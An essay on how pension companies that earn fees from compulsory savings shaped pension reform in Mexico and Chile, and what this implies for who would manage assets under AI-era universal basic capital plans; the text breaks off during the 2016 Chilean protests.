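# How Industries That Profit from the Status Quo Shape AI Transition Policy: Evidence from Pension Reform

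## Pensions, household wealth and the question of AI gains

AI transition policy governs how an economy adjusts to artificial intelligence, including who receives the gains. Economists, governments and AI companies have proposed taxes, cash payments, investment accounts in each citizen's name and funds that the state would own on everyone's behalf. Several of these plans would create a very large pool of assets, and someone would have to own those assets and be paid to invest them.

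Governments have faced a similar problem with pensions. In 1981 Chile replaced its public pension with compulsory savings accounts run by private companies. By 2014, twenty-nine other countries had done the same, wholly or in part, and more than half of the thirty later reversed at least some of the change. The fees gave the companies a reason to defend the accounts, while finance ministers who were short of money had a reason to take them over.

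### One worker, two pension systems

Take a worker who earns 1,000 a month, in any currency, and must put 10 per cent of it towards old age.

Under a pay-as-you-go pension, the 100 goes to a public social insurance office, which does not invest it but spends it almost at once on the pensions of people who have already retired. The worker gets a recorded claim on the contributions of the next generation. Most such schemes pay a defined benefit, which means the law sets the pension by a formula, usually based on past wages and years of contribution. *Reversing Pension Privatization* (Ortiz, Durán-Valverde and colleagues, 2018) gives the minimum standard of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, as 40 per cent of a reference wage after thirty years. Under that standard, the worker would retire on at least 400 a month, however the stock market had performed.

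A pay-as-you-go pension scheme is vulnerable when fewer people pay in for each pensioner. *Recent pension reforms* (2025), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports 22 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and projects 52 in 2050. Suppose everyone of working age paid in 100 a month and the scheme divided the money equally among everyone aged 65 or over. Each older person would have received about 455 in 2000 and about 300 in 2025, and would receive about 190 in 2050. Wage growth softens the fall, because the same contribution rate raises more money from higher wages. With a constant contribution rate, the scheme can therefore give its members a return equal to the growth of the total wage bill. If average wages grow by 1.5 per cent a year and the workforce shrinks by 0.5 per cent, the return is about 1 per cent. A government that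 has promised more must raise contributions, cut pensions, make people work longer or use general taxes.

With an individual account, the same 100 goes to a pension company, a private firm licensed by the state to manage compulsory savings. The company deducts its fee and invests the rest in bonds and shares held in the worker's name. This is a defined contribution scheme, in which the law fixes the contribution but nobody guarantees the pension. Ignoring fees, 100 a month for forty years grows to about 114,000 at a return of 4 per cent a year above inflation, and to about 72,000 at 2 per cent. Spread evenly over twenty years of retirement, these sums pay about 475 and 300 a month respectively. The worker bears the risk of a lower return, and also the risk of living longer than twenty years in retirement, unless the savings go into an annuity, a contract under which an insurance company pays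 an income for life.

The two pairs of terms do not match exactly. Poland, Italy, Latvia and Sweden run "notional" accounts, which are defined-contribution but hold no investments. The state credits the worker's 100 to an account on paper, adds interest at a rate it sets, and spends the cash on today's pensioners. The state can also manage accounts that hold real bonds and shares. Kazakhstan moved all of its individual accounts into one state-run fund in 2013.

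Supporters of invested accounts see power as the main difference between these accounts and pay-as-you-go pensions. Kristian Niemietz makes this case in *The World Bank's 'Averting the Old-Age Crisis' revisited, 32 years on*, published in 2026 by ECAEF, a free-market think tank in Liechtenstein. Niemietz argues that savers in accounts acquire assets, while members of a pay-as-you-go scheme acquire political promises. A government can declare that a pension entitlement worth 100,000 is now worth 120,000, but it cannot create another 20,000 of factories and patents in somebody's account.

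When the worker's 100 starts to go into an account, the state has to find other money for the pensioner who used to live on it. This expense is the transition cost, and it lasts for decades. Most governments borrowed to cover it, and the new pension companies bought much of the debt. According to the ILO's *Reversing Pension Privatization* (2018), a short brief with the same title as the longer paper, government bonds at first made up around 80 per cent of the accounts' assets in Hungary, El Salvador and Bolivia. To that extent the worker's 100 still went to the pensioner, but the pension company now charged a fee and the state owed interest.

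### The World Bank and the ILO

Chile's reform, introduced by a military government, ended employers' contributions and required employers to raise wages by 11 per cent instead. Peru followed in 1993, Argentina and Colombia in 1994, Hungary and Kazakhstan in 1998, and Poland in 1999. Most countries did not make such reforms, but Ortiz and colleagues count thirty that had by 2014: fourteen in Latin America, fourteen in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and Nigeria and Ghana. Some, such as Mexico and Kazakhstan, replaced the public pension entirely. Argentina, Hungary, Poland and many others kept a smaller public pension and diverted only part of each contribution to private accounts.

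The World Bank did more than anyone to spread the idea abroad. Its 1994 report, *Averting the Old Age Crisis*, recommended three "pillars": a small public pension to prevent poverty, a larger compulsory pillar of privately managed accounts, and voluntary saving. The Bank's economists argued that ageing made generous public pensions unaffordable and that the accounts would supply long-term capital to countries with thin financial markets. They expected more people to contribute once they saw the money as their own. They also expected politicians to find it hard to interfere with private property, but this proved wrong in 2008.

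*Social policy learning inside the World Bank* (Heneghan, 2022) draws on twenty-five interviews with officials and experts from both sides. The Bank organised conferences, made loans and sent staff to help write pension reforms. It had allies in the US aid agency, the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank) and the pension industry. It had the most leverage in post-communist countries, which depended on international lenders for capital.

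The ILO opposed the campaign from the start. Its specialists wanted to keep public schemes and adjust the retirement age, contribution rate and benefit formula as populations aged. They objected that accounts moved investment risk onto workers and that poorer states could not afford the transition, but they lost for about a decade. Emmanuel Reynaud, a former ILO branch director, told Heneghan that his strategy "was to change the battlefield", and the organisation turned its attention to people in poor countries who had no pension.

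Evidence could not have settled the whole dispute, since the Bank judged a pension system first by its effect on public finances and growth, and the ILO by the income it gave old people. But the Bank's own evaluators did provide evidence on some points. In *Pension Reform and the Development of Pension Systems* (2006), they found that pension coverage had not risen in many countries with private pillars and that the hoped-for gains in saving and capital markets remained "largely unrealized". They also found that Bank-supported reforms had often helped public finances, and that returns on the invested pensions had outpaced wage growth in most countries, which supporters of accounts can fairly cite. The two sides ended up close on transition costs. Robert Holzmann, who directed the Bank's social protection work in the mid-2000s, told Heneghan that the Bank had underestimated them. He thought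 negotiators were perhaps afraid that pressing the point would kill the reform.

### Counting the reversals

A reversal is a law that returns some or all privately managed contributions or assets to the state scheme, so the term covers a wide range of changes. The usual count comes from Ortiz and colleagues, all staff of the ILO, which is a party to the dispute. They listed eighteen countries that had fully or partially reversed privatization by 2018, and concluded that "the privatization experiment has failed" and that time had proved the ILO right. The laws and dates are public record, but the conclusion is the ILO's own judgment.

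The ILO's brief divides the eighteen countries into two equal groups. Nine ended the accounts: Argentina, Hungary, Poland, Bolivia, Russia, the Czech Republic, Venezuela, Ecuador and Nicaragua. The last three repealed their laws within about five years of passing them. The other nine only cut the accounts back. Latvia, for instance, reduced the share of wages going into them from 8 to 2 per cent. Bulgaria cancelled a planned increase, which returned nothing to the state and so hardly counts as a reversal. Kazakhstan is a borderline case, because savers kept their accounts and lost only their private managers. Twelve of the thirty countries are not on the ILO's list: Chile, Peru, Colombia, Uruguay, Mexico, El Salvador, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Panama, Armenia, Nigeria and Ghana.

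Since 2018, the sharpest moves against private accounts have come in countries the ILO had already counted. Estonia made its accounts voluntary in 2021 and let people withdraw the money at any working age. Reinson's *Five Years Since the Estonian 2nd Pension Pillar Reform* reports that more than a third of eligible savers had done so by 2025. Lithuania's parliament approved a similar exit in 2025, according to Better Finance, a European federation of investors and savers. Because these laws extend earlier reversals, the number of countries remains eighteen.

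Elsewhere, governments have been adding to individual accounts. In January 2025 Chile's Congress passed a law requiring employers to pay a new 7 per cent contribution, split between individual accounts and a social security fund, according to the ILO's *Social Protection Monitor*. In *Where next with pension policy change in Latin America?*, Carrera and Angelaki (2025) expect the Chilean reform to challenge the dominance of the private pillar, whereas Uruguay has strengthened both its public and private pillars. Mexico now tops up private pensions with a large public guarantee. The pension model that the World Bank proposed in 1994 is still rare even among rich countries. Niemietz, who regrets this, finds only three that clearly match it: Switzerland, Australia and the Netherlands.

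### Why AI raises the same question

The 100 that goes to the social insurance office and the 100 that goes to the pension company both come out of somebody's pay, so a fall in the labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, would reduce funding for both pension systems. The rest of national income, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines and companies.

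Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey from September 2026, work out when AI would push the labour share towards zero. In their framework, output requires physical capital, which includes computer chips and robots, and it requires instructions that tell the machines what to do. People and AI both supply instructions, and the total supply S is, in their worked example,

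S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where H is human cognitive work, AI is the work of the software, β is a weight between 0 and 1, and ω measures how easily one can replace the other. Everything turns on the sign of ω. If it is negative, people and AI need each other. However much AI there is, S cannot exceed a fixed multiple of H, so human work stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income. If ω is positive, AI can do the work alone. Human work then becomes a vanishing part of S, and the labour share goes to zero.

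If AI takes over some essential tasks but cannot do others, people move into the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid. After a possibly long transition, labour's share of income becomes stable again. The strong conclusion therefore holds only if AI can replace people in *all* essential tasks. Growiec and colleagues call this scenario plausible and say that it has not happened yet. If it did, the income would flow to the owners of the chips and robots that run AI software rather than to the owners of the software, which is cheap to copy.

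Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, describe a less drastic outcome. In their model, AI replaces only some workers, such as translators and routine coders, whose wages fall. The pay of doctors and teachers rises in line with the economy, and the pay of engineers who build AI rises faster. A tax on the winners' wages could then compensate the losers, so nobody would need to be given shares. The model leaves out ordinary capital, which is central to the work of Growiec and colleagues, so it cannot rule out a shift from labour to capital. It is still a reason to think that AI could greatly widen inequality while wages remain the thing to tax.

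If income moves to capital, it goes to the people who own the capital, and ownership is far more concentrated than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They see two broad remedies. A government can leave ownership as it is, tax the returns and pay everyone a basic income, or it can adopt universal basic capital, which gives everyone ownership of income-producing assets, in accounts or through a shared fund. They expect capital owners to resist the first by avoiding the tax and by lobbying for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Their framework leaves out fund managers and fees, and the universal basic capital plans now on offer differ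 on both.

Any such plan has to settle who holds the assets, who earns money by managing them, and who can change the rules. The pension record is useful here because it shows how existing systems have settled these questions. A pay-as-you-go pension has almost no assets, public employees run it, and parliament can rewrite the formula. In Argentina's private system, workers owned the savings and companies earned the fees, but parliament could still change the rules, and the state took over the accounts of about 9.5 million people between October and December 2008.

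Growiec and colleagues warn that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell or accumulate their holdings, so citizens would have to own capital they could not cash in. Pension savers have faced that restriction for decades, and Estonia is a test of what they do when a government lifts it.

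## How management fees create an interest in keeping a system

Savers pay a pension company to manage their accounts even when they cannot withdraw the money. The company is a fee-earning incumbent, a firm whose income depends on an existing rule that sends it other people's money to manage. If parliament repeals the rule, the company loses its business, whether or not savers end up with better pensions.

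### From the wage to the profit

Mexico replaced its pay-as-you-go pension with individual accounts in July 1997. *Sales Force and Competition in Financial Product Markets* (Hastings, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2013) traces what happened to the contributions. Each month, 6.5 per cent of a worker's wage went to a pension company, most of it from the employer.

The company could charge a fee on contributions, taken once before it invested the money, or a fee on assets, taken every year as a percentage of everything in the account. Santander, the Spanish bank, charged both. It quoted its contribution fee as 1.70 per cent of the wage. Since the contribution rate was 6.5 per cent of the wage, the fee took 26 per cent of the contribution. So Santander kept 17 of the worker's 65, invested 48, and then took 1 per cent of the balance every year.

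A year after the launch, the companies charged an average contribution fee of 23 per cent, so 77 of every 100 pesos paid in reached the account. Even if the money earned 5 per cent a year above inflation, a deposit of 100 pesos would be worth only 95.4 after five years. The companies paid their sales agents and running costs out of the fees, and within five years they were earning an average annual return of 39 per cent on what they spent.

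Comparing a contribution fee with an asset fee takes a little more arithmetic, because the asset fee falls on the same money again and again. Suppose a worker saves one unit at the end of each year for n years, at a return of r. The final balance is

B(r) = ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r

A worker who saves one unit a year for 40 years at a 5 per cent return ends up with about 121 units. A yearly fee of 1 per cent of assets cuts the return to about 4 per cent and the final balance to about 95, which is 21 per cent less. A fee of 21 per cent on every contribution, with no later charges, would have the same effect. In general, a yearly asset fee of c is equivalent to a contribution fee of 1 − B(r − c)/B(r), where B(r) is the final balance at a yearly return of r. Since 40 of the 121 units are the worker's own savings, the 1 per cent fee costs nearly a third of the investment gain. A fee of 0.1 per cent,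 the ceiling for Trump Accounts, the new American investment accounts for children, would cost about 2.4 per cent of the final balance.

The annual equivalent of a contribution fee depends heavily on how long the money stays invested. In Mexico, a fee of 1 per cent of wages (15.4 per cent of the contribution) was equivalent to about 0.7 per cent of assets a year for somebody with forty years left until retirement, and about 3.6 per cent a year for somebody with ten years left.

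The type of fee also affects which laws threaten a company. A company that depends on contribution fees loses its income as soon as the government redirects new contributions to the state, even if existing accounts are left alone. One that depends on asset fees can survive that for years, but not a transfer of the accumulated savings. Most Mexican companies charged much more on contributions, and much less on assets, than a firm planning for a decade or more would have. Hastings and colleagues suggest that the companies may have doubted the new system would last, or expected tighter regulation. That is plausible, but the economists estimated the companies' planning horizons by choosing values that made their model fit the fees.

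Fees have since fallen a long way, but they still bring the industry about 48 billion pesos a year, or about 2.8 billion dollars, shared among ten companies. The peso figure is the average fee, 0.538 per cent of assets, multiplied by the national pool of 9.0 trillion pesos. Both numbers come from *La CONSAR reafirma su compromiso de resguardar el patrimonio pensionario* (2026), a bulletin from IMCP, Mexico's institute of public accountants. The conversion uses 17 pesos to the dollar, the rate implied by Allende's *Mexico's Pension Funds Manage MX$8.3 Trillion in 2025* (2026).

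### Small losers and large winners

According to *Esto te cobrará de comisión tu Afore en 2027* (Nolasco, 2026), the Mexican regulator, Consar, approved a cut in the average fee for 2027 from 0.54 to 0.53 per cent in November 2026. On a pool of 9 trillion pesos, a hundredth of a percentage point is worth 900 million pesos a year. That is about 13 pesos, or less than a dollar, for each of some 70 million accounts, and an average of 90 million pesos for each of the ten companies.

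Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why pension fund companies are more likely than savers to lobby over fees. A lower fee benefits every saver, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A company with a fifth of the market gets a fifth of any gain to the industry, so its lobbying can pay for itself even if its rivals contribute nothing. A few companies can also agree on a common position and notice when one of them doesn't do its share.

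George Stigler applied similar reasoning to governments in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Politicians can make rules that benefit an organised industry, which can offer them money, jobs and information in return, so industries tend to get the regulation they want. Hyde, Moizer and colleagues (2024), in *Failure in Fully Funded Pensions*, extend the argument to pension companies from a free-market standpoint. But they note that most countries that adopted compulsory accounts had hardly any fund management industry beforehand, so the industry can seldom have brought about the reform. The state created the companies, which then had an interest in keeping the system. This is an example of what political scientists call policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it survives.

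Pension fees do not fit Olson's account perfectly, because they add up to a large loss over a working life. Mexico's average fee in 2008 was 1.887 per cent of assets. At a return of 5 per cent, that fee would have reduced the final balance of someone who saved for forty years by 36 per cent. But companies deduct the fees before workers receive their savings, and the effect appears decades later. In a survey of 7,500 Mexican account holders in 2010 and 2011, nearly 80 per cent could name their pension company, but fewer than 10 per cent knew what it charged.

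Large, scattered groups do sometimes win, which is the main objection to Olson and Stigler. Olson allowed for this where an organisation, such as a union, can offer benefits only to its members. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), described another route, in which a politician or campaigner takes up the cause of an unorganised public and wins credit for it. Savers are also voters, and they far outnumber pension companies. Olson and Stigler's theory is better at predicting who will lobby in an ordinary year than who will win once a president has made fees an issue, as Mexico's did in 2020.

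### Why competition did not lower fees

Competition should have protected savers who never lobbied. The designers of Mexico's pension system licensed seventeen companies, barred any of them from holding more than 20 per cent of the market and gave the record-keeping to a single central processor to save money. Investment rules were so tight that the companies all sold nearly the same fund, made up mainly of Mexican government bonds. In a textbook market, savers would have chosen the cheapest company.

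The three pension companies with the largest market shares, Santander, Banamex and Bancomer, each charged 1.70 per cent of wages, while several others charged less and took no asset fee. Santander's average customer paid almost three times what the cheapest company would have charged them. XXI, which shared its brand with the state social security institute, was one of the most expensive companies on average.

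Workers had trouble finding the cheapest company, partly because it depended on their circumstances. Somebody with high wages and an empty account needed a low contribution fee, while somebody with a large balance who had left formal employment needed a low asset fee. Consar ran advertisements telling people to pick the right company, but left out fees to stay impartial. Leaving was also hard, because the company the worker wanted to leave handled the transfer paperwork. Almost nobody switched between 1997 and 2005. Once a company had signed up a worker, it could expect to keep the account, so it had little reason to cut its fee.

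So the companies competed through sales agents. A year after the launch, more than 90,000 Mexicans were selling pensions in shopping centres, offices and neighbourhoods. Hastings and colleagues interviewed some of them and obtained one company's training materials, which covered workers' hopes and fears but did not discuss fees. Fewer than a fifth of the companies' television advertisements mentioned costs or returns. One company that promised not to take a bite out of the saver's apple had the highest asset fee in the market, 4.75 per cent.

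### Measuring what the sales agents did

The companies with the largest sales forces charged high fees and had many customers, but this does not prove that the agents caused the high fees. A company might send its agents to places where people already cared little about price. To separate the two explanations, Hastings and colleagues used Consar's records of every contribution to every account from 1997 to 2007 and the register of agents, which showed where each one worked. They measured exposure to agents as the number of agents per thousand account holders in a municipality.

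Their model gives the appeal of company j to worker i as

u = λC + δ + ε

where C is what the company would cost that worker over about ten years, λ is the weight the worker puts on cost, δ is the pull of the brand and ε is chance. Fees were the same across the country, but C differed even between neighbours, because wages, balances and job histories differed. That variation let the economists estimate λ. They did so separately in 3,699 groups of workers who shared an age band, sex, wage band and municipality, and then checked whether λ and δ changed with the number of agents.

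To estimate the brand effect, they also needed differences in agent numbers that had nothing to do with the worker's own tastes. They used the profitability of the worker's neighbours in other age and wage groups, which drew agents to the area for reasons unrelated to that worker. They used rival banks' local branches and the local share of formal private-sector jobs in a similar way.

Workers put 30 per cent less weight on cost where the total number of agents was one standard deviation higher (about 2.5 more agents per thousand account holders). A similar increase in one company's own agents raised the appeal of its brand by about half, a far larger effect than bank branches had. Both effects were greatest among men, the young and the low-paid. If agents had mainly been informing people, as the industry maintains, workers who met more of them should have become more sensitive to cost.

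The economists then simulated what would have happened to total fees under different remedies.

| Simulated change | Effect on total fees |
|---|---|
| Agents have no influence; companies keep their fees | −17% |
| Agents have no influence; companies reset their fees | −62% |
| A government fund charges only 0.1% of assets | Total rises under a loose fee cap; low-paid workers pay 20% more |
| The least cost-conscious quarter of savers become more so | −34% |
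| The same, plus the government fund | −39% |
| Government fund, more cost-conscious savers and no agent influence | −73.5% |
| Every company charges 0.75% of assets and nothing on contributions | About −75% |

The government fund fails on its own because few people notice it. In the simulation, it wins about 6 per cent of the market. Several rivals give up on the cost-conscious customers it attracts and charge the rest as much as the cap allows. The low-paid pay the most as a result, because they are the least sensitive to cost. Once savers pay attention to fees, it no longer makes sense for rivals to raise them, and the government fund helps a little.

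These simplified exercises leave out the cost of making people more cost-conscious and assume that companies would not move their agents in response. The data also cannot show whether agents confused people about costs or persuaded them that other things mattered more. For that reason, Hastings and colleagues drew conclusions only about what workers paid, not about overall welfare.

In 2005, Consar had tried to make people more cost-conscious by combining the two fees into one official index and requiring agents to show customers a comparison table and get their signature. Workers became at least four times as sensitive to the index. But the index combined the fees the same way for everyone, and as Duarte and Hastings point out in *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms*, the company with the lower index was often more expensive for a particular worker. Other governments rely less on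 savers' choices. Chile assigns new savers to the company that bids the lowest fee, and Sweden puts people who make no choice into a low-fee public fund.

### Mexico's fee cap

The average fee in Mexico fell from 1.887 per cent of assets in 2008 to 0.922 per cent in 2020 without a statutory formula, though Consar had to approve each company's fee. According to Consar's *Informe al Congreso* for the third quarter of 2025, the companies' fee income still rose from 31 billion to 49 billion pesos in constant prices over the same period, because the pool of assets grew faster than the fee fell.

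In December 2020 Mexico's Congress approved the president's pension reform, which capped management fees. *Comisiones de las AFORE para 2022* (CEFP, 2021) describes the cap as the simple average of the fees that similar systems charge in the United States, Colombia and Chile. When it took effect in 2022, the average fee dropped from 0.808 to 0.566 per cent, and fee income fell by a third in real terms. Consar (2021) had authorised a fee of 0.57 per cent for each of eight private companies and 0.53 per cent for the public one. Since then the private companies have lowered their fees together as the cap has fallen, and they hardly compete on price. For a worker who saves for forty years at a 5 per cent return, the current fee reduces the final balance by about 12 per cent.

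El Economista's *Disminución de comisiones de las afores en el 2027 ahorrará 6,000 millones* (2026) puts the total saving to workers at 253 billion pesos by 2031. That estimate depends on what fees would have been without a cap, and they were already falling. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in October 2025 on the grounds that the companies manage money that belongs to workers, according to the newspaper El Cronista.

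The scattered savers won a lower fee, but the same reform also raised compulsory contributions, which reached 10.6 per cent of wages in 2026 and are due to reach 15 per cent by 2030. The pool was worth 20.3 per cent of GDP in 2024, and official projections put it at about 34 per cent in 2030. At a fee of 0.53 per cent, the industry would then collect about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 0.11 per cent in 2024. All ten companies are still in business, and their profits rose by 30 per cent in 2025. El Cronista reports that both the industry and Consar attribute the rise mainly to returns on the capital that companies must invest alongside their customers. The smaller companies have less room to absorb the lower fee because their fixed costs have not fallen with it.

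### What savers got for the fee

The companies' best argument is their return. Consar reports that it averaged 4.97 per cent a year above inflation from the start of the system to September 2025. The earlier accounts, which the central bank ran from 1992, paid 2 per cent. Saving one unit a year for forty years produces about 60 units at 2 per cent and, even after the steep charges of 1998, about 80 at 5 per cent. On these figures, a worker would have been better off with the private company, provided the return lasted.

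There are two reasons to discount this return. It counts only money that reached the fund and leaves out the 23 per cent that companies took beforehand. In the early years, much of it was also interest on government bonds, which the state could have credited to workers directly at the same cost to taxpayers. More recently the funds have had a wider choice of investments. Over the three years to September 2025 they earned 13.0 per cent a year before inflation, more than Mexican government bonds (11.2) or Mexican shares (11.9) but less than global shares (17.4).

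Amafore (2026), the companies' association, stresses that more than 57 per cent of the pool is investment growth. That is little evidence of skill, because compounding alone makes growth two thirds of the final balance in the example of one unit a year at 5 per cent.

Now that fees are nearly uniform, differences between the companies' returns matter more. From December 2019 to September 2025 the best, Profuturo, earned 9.08 per cent a year before fees and the worst, Coppel, earned 7.37, a gap three times the fee. If good managers keep such a lead, they are worth paying for. An earlier test by Duarte and Hastings found no persistent differences, but the companies' portfolios were nearly identical then. Savers seem to be responding a little. In the first nine months of 2025 Sura and Profuturo, which had the highest returns, gained the most accounts, and Coppel had a net loss of 227,000. But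 only about 2 per cent of accounts moved, and Coppel still had more invested accounts than any other company.

Hyde and colleagues argue that private pensions generally perform poorly because strict state rules on investment and entry stifle competition, and they favor deregulation. The Mexican record partly supports this, since companies that must all hold the same bonds have little except their brand to compete on. But the companies were free to compete on price from the beginning, and they hired sales agents instead.

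It is harder to credit the fees with deepening capital markets, because the World Bank's evaluators found little such deepening. Mexico's pool of pension savings is now large enough to matter to the whole economy, which has drawn the government's attention. According to Consar's *Informe al Congreso* (2025) for the previous quarter, Consar adjusted the limits on property and other structured investments in October 2024, under a law that directs workers' savings mainly towards Mexican jobs, housing and infrastructure.

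## How Chile's pension companies turned savings into political power

Chile's pension companies, known as AFPs, have managed compulsory savings since May 1981, longer than those of any other country. Seven of them now manage about 200 billion dollars, according to *El salto de las startups al negocio de las AFP* (Pelfort, 2026). They charge a percentage of each worker's wage, on top of the 10 per cent that goes into the worker's account, so their income depends on the law that requires workers to contribute every month. They have kept that law through the return to democracy in 1990, mass protests and two attempts to write a new constitution.

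### The fight inside the military government

On 14 October 1980 General Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, opened a secret meeting of the military junta by asking of the proposed pension accounts, "Who will manage the money?" He told the meeting that "here we have a bunch of crooks", and he raised the same worry fourteen times in one session. He suggested that the central bank or some other state body might hold the savings. Ten days later the junta passed the pension law, which put private companies in charge of them. In *Are powerful dictators free from "the market as prison"?*, Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea try to explain why he gave way, using the junta's minutes, unpublished government papers, press archives and interviews with participants.

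Two kinds of business group had backed the September 1973 coup against Salvador Allende, the socialist president. Traditional conglomerates, such as the Edwards group, which owned the newspaper *El Mercurio*, had roughly half of their companies in industry. Financial conglomerates had about two thirds or more of theirs in banking, insurance, trade and property, and could adjust quickly to new rules. Executives from both met for lunch every Monday from 1971. Navy officers told them that a coup needed an economic programme, so they commissioned one from a team of executives and "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists with ties to the University of Chicago. The plan, nicknamed The Brick, already included compulsory individual accounts. It drew on a 1972 report about private retirement saving in the United States by Miguel Kast, an economist who later became a minister.

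Chile could have introduced individual accounts without having private companies manage them. In 1975 the labour minister, General Nicanor Díaz, published a bill under which non-profit bodies run by workers would have managed the accounts. Businessmen came to his office to tell him that workers could not do this efficiently, and the unions did not support him either. Sergio Fernández, a civilian who had worked on the Chicago Boys' version, replaced him in March 1976, and the junta never discussed the bill again.

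By then the financial groups had overtaken the traditional groups. The price of copper, Chile's main export, collapsed in 1974, and the regime had trouble borrowing abroad. Two financial groups, Vial and Cruzat-Larraín, controlled the channels through which Chile still received foreign loans. In April 1975 Pinochet adopted the drastic austerity programme they favoured and put economists linked to them in charge of the economic ministries. The recession let the groups buy state companies cheaply, and their friends in government told them about policy changes in advance. By 1978 the two groups held about two fifths of the private banks' assets and just over half of Chile's foreign credit.

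The last serious opponent of the private accounts, General Gustavo Leigh, lost his seat in the junta in July 1978. That December Pinochet made José Piñera labour minister. Piñera had been a senior executive at Cruzat-Larraín and had argued for private accounts in a magazine the group had bought. He promised the junta that the change would mean "zero cost for the state" and that workers who owned savings would strike less. To argue that the old system was bankrupt, the government relied on a secret budget office report. The report assumed that every worker would leave the old system at once, so it left out the contributions that would have paid for the pensions. Many workers did leave, and the transition cost was large. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea cite an estimate that the deficit ran at 5.7 per cent of GDP between 1981 and 1998, more than double its level in the late 1970s.

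Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea explain the outcome with two concepts from research on business and politics. Instrumental power is influence that comes from deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations, hiring officials and campaigning. The Monday lunches, Piñera's appointment and a run of *El Mercurio* editorials in September 1980 are examples. Structural power is influence that comes from governments' fear of losing an industry's investment or credit. Businesses don't need to organise to have this power, because a minister who expects investors to leave may drop a plan before anybody complains. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea add that the same fear can lead a government to pass a law that investors want. They argue that Pinochet accepted the groups' pension plan because he needed their investment to produce growth and secure his rule.

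The minutes prove that Pinochet had doubts, but his reason for dropping them is inferred. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea quote nobody at the meeting who warned that investment would fall. Older studies by Silvia Borzutzky and Rossana Castiglioni give more weight to his personal control of the state and to the ideas of his economists. It probably also mattered that Piñera arrived with a finished bill, while Pinochet had only a vague idea about the central bank. The officers who planned the 1973 coup had also lacked a detailed economic plan and had turned to the same group of economists.

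Applicants registered 57 possible names for pension companies between 15 October and 4 November 1980, before the government announced the reform on 6 November. Conglomerates or other large business interests owned ten of the first eleven companies, with Cruzat-Larraín and Vial owning two each. A former finance minister chaired Provida, one of the Cruzat-Larraín companies. The armed forces kept their own public pensions.

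Pinochet's fears about the two groups came true within three years. Both collapsed in the financial crisis of 1982 and 1983, and the state took over their banks, which also gave it control of several pension companies. The state chose to sell these pension companies in the mid-1980s, largely to American financial firms.

### Building power after 1981

In *How to Build and Wield Business Power*, Bril-Mascarenhas and Maillet (2018) ask how an industry that did not exist before 1981 kept its rules through decades of discontent among most voters. They follow the industry from the 1980s to the 2010s and use commission reports, the legislative record, industry publications and the press to reconstruct what happened each time somebody openly challenged it. They look for slow "power-building investments" that benefit companies years later and for the tactics companies use during a conflict.

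The growth of the funds gave pension companies structural power. Their assets rose from 23 per cent of GDP in 1990 to about 70 per cent in 2014. The companies placed much of this money in bank deposits, bank and company bonds, and shares, so Chile's banks and large firms came to depend on it. For example, a bank can offer a 25-year fixed-rate mortgage if it can sell long-term bonds, and in Chile the pension companies were the obvious buyers. Any finance minister who thought about sending contributions elsewhere had to consider who would buy these bonds instead. Other businesses shared this concern, which gave the few pension companies allies across the economy.

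The industry built instrumental power partly by hiring people from government. Besides the former finance minister at Provida, the first companies' boards included a former agriculture minister and a former central bank president, as Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea report. After 1990 the industry recruited from both sides of politics. In 2014 its association chose Rodrigo Pérez Mackenna as its head. He had just left the cabinet of the conservative president Sebastián Piñera, José's brother. The following year the association chose a former adviser to the government of the centre-left president Ricardo Lagos as its general manager.

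Hiring former officials is weaker evidence of political influence than it looks. A heavily regulated company has good reason to hire people who understand the law, and taking such a job proves nothing about the decisions an official made in office. But former officials know whom to call and how a bill moves through a ministry, and savers had nobody comparable. The prospect of a well-paid job may also make officials less willing to anger the industry, although this is hard to observe.

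### Three challenges, 2006 to 2018

Michelle Bachelet, a Socialist, won the presidency in 2006 after promising to reform pensions. Many Chileans had worked informally or had gaps in their careers, so their accounts were going to provide tiny pensions. Bachelet appointed a council under the economist Mario Marcel, which heard from the pension companies' association and many others. Her bill proposed a tax-funded pension for the poorest 60 per cent of older people. It would also have let banks set up pension companies, which could have allowed the state-owned bank to compete with the existing ones.

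The companies had little reason to fight the tax-funded pension, which cost them nothing and made low private pensions less of a scandal. They had more reason to oppose new competitors. Opponents of letting banks into the market argued that it would concentrate financial power and create conflicts of interest, since a bank might use workers' savings to support its own clients. Congress removed the clause that would have let banks in. The 2008 law did abolish flat-rate fees, which fell hardest on low-paid workers, and it assigned new workers to whichever company bid the lowest fee, but it did not move existing savers.

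In June 2014, during her second term, Bachelet sent Congress a bill to create a state-owned pension company. The industry association's president complained that no industry could stand three structural changes in so short a time. Bachelet had also appointed a new commission of Chilean and foreign experts. In 2015, twelve members voted to keep the private system and strengthen the tax-funded pension, eleven voted to move part of the contributions into a collective scheme, and one, the Polish economist Leokadia Oręziak, voted to return entirely to pay-as-you-go. The bill never became law, and the commission's division made delay easy to justify regardless of what the industry did.

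The largest challenge came from outside government. In July 2016 Chileans learned that a former prison service official was receiving a very high pension from the separate scheme for the uniformed services. The No+AFP ("no more AFPs") movement, led by trade unionists, organised marches across the country. Organisers estimated that 600,000 people marched in Santiago on 21 August, while the police estimated 80,000. Bachelet responded with a plan for employers to pay a new contribution of 5 per cent of wages, which a public body would manage. Three percentage points would go to the worker's own account and two to a shared fund.

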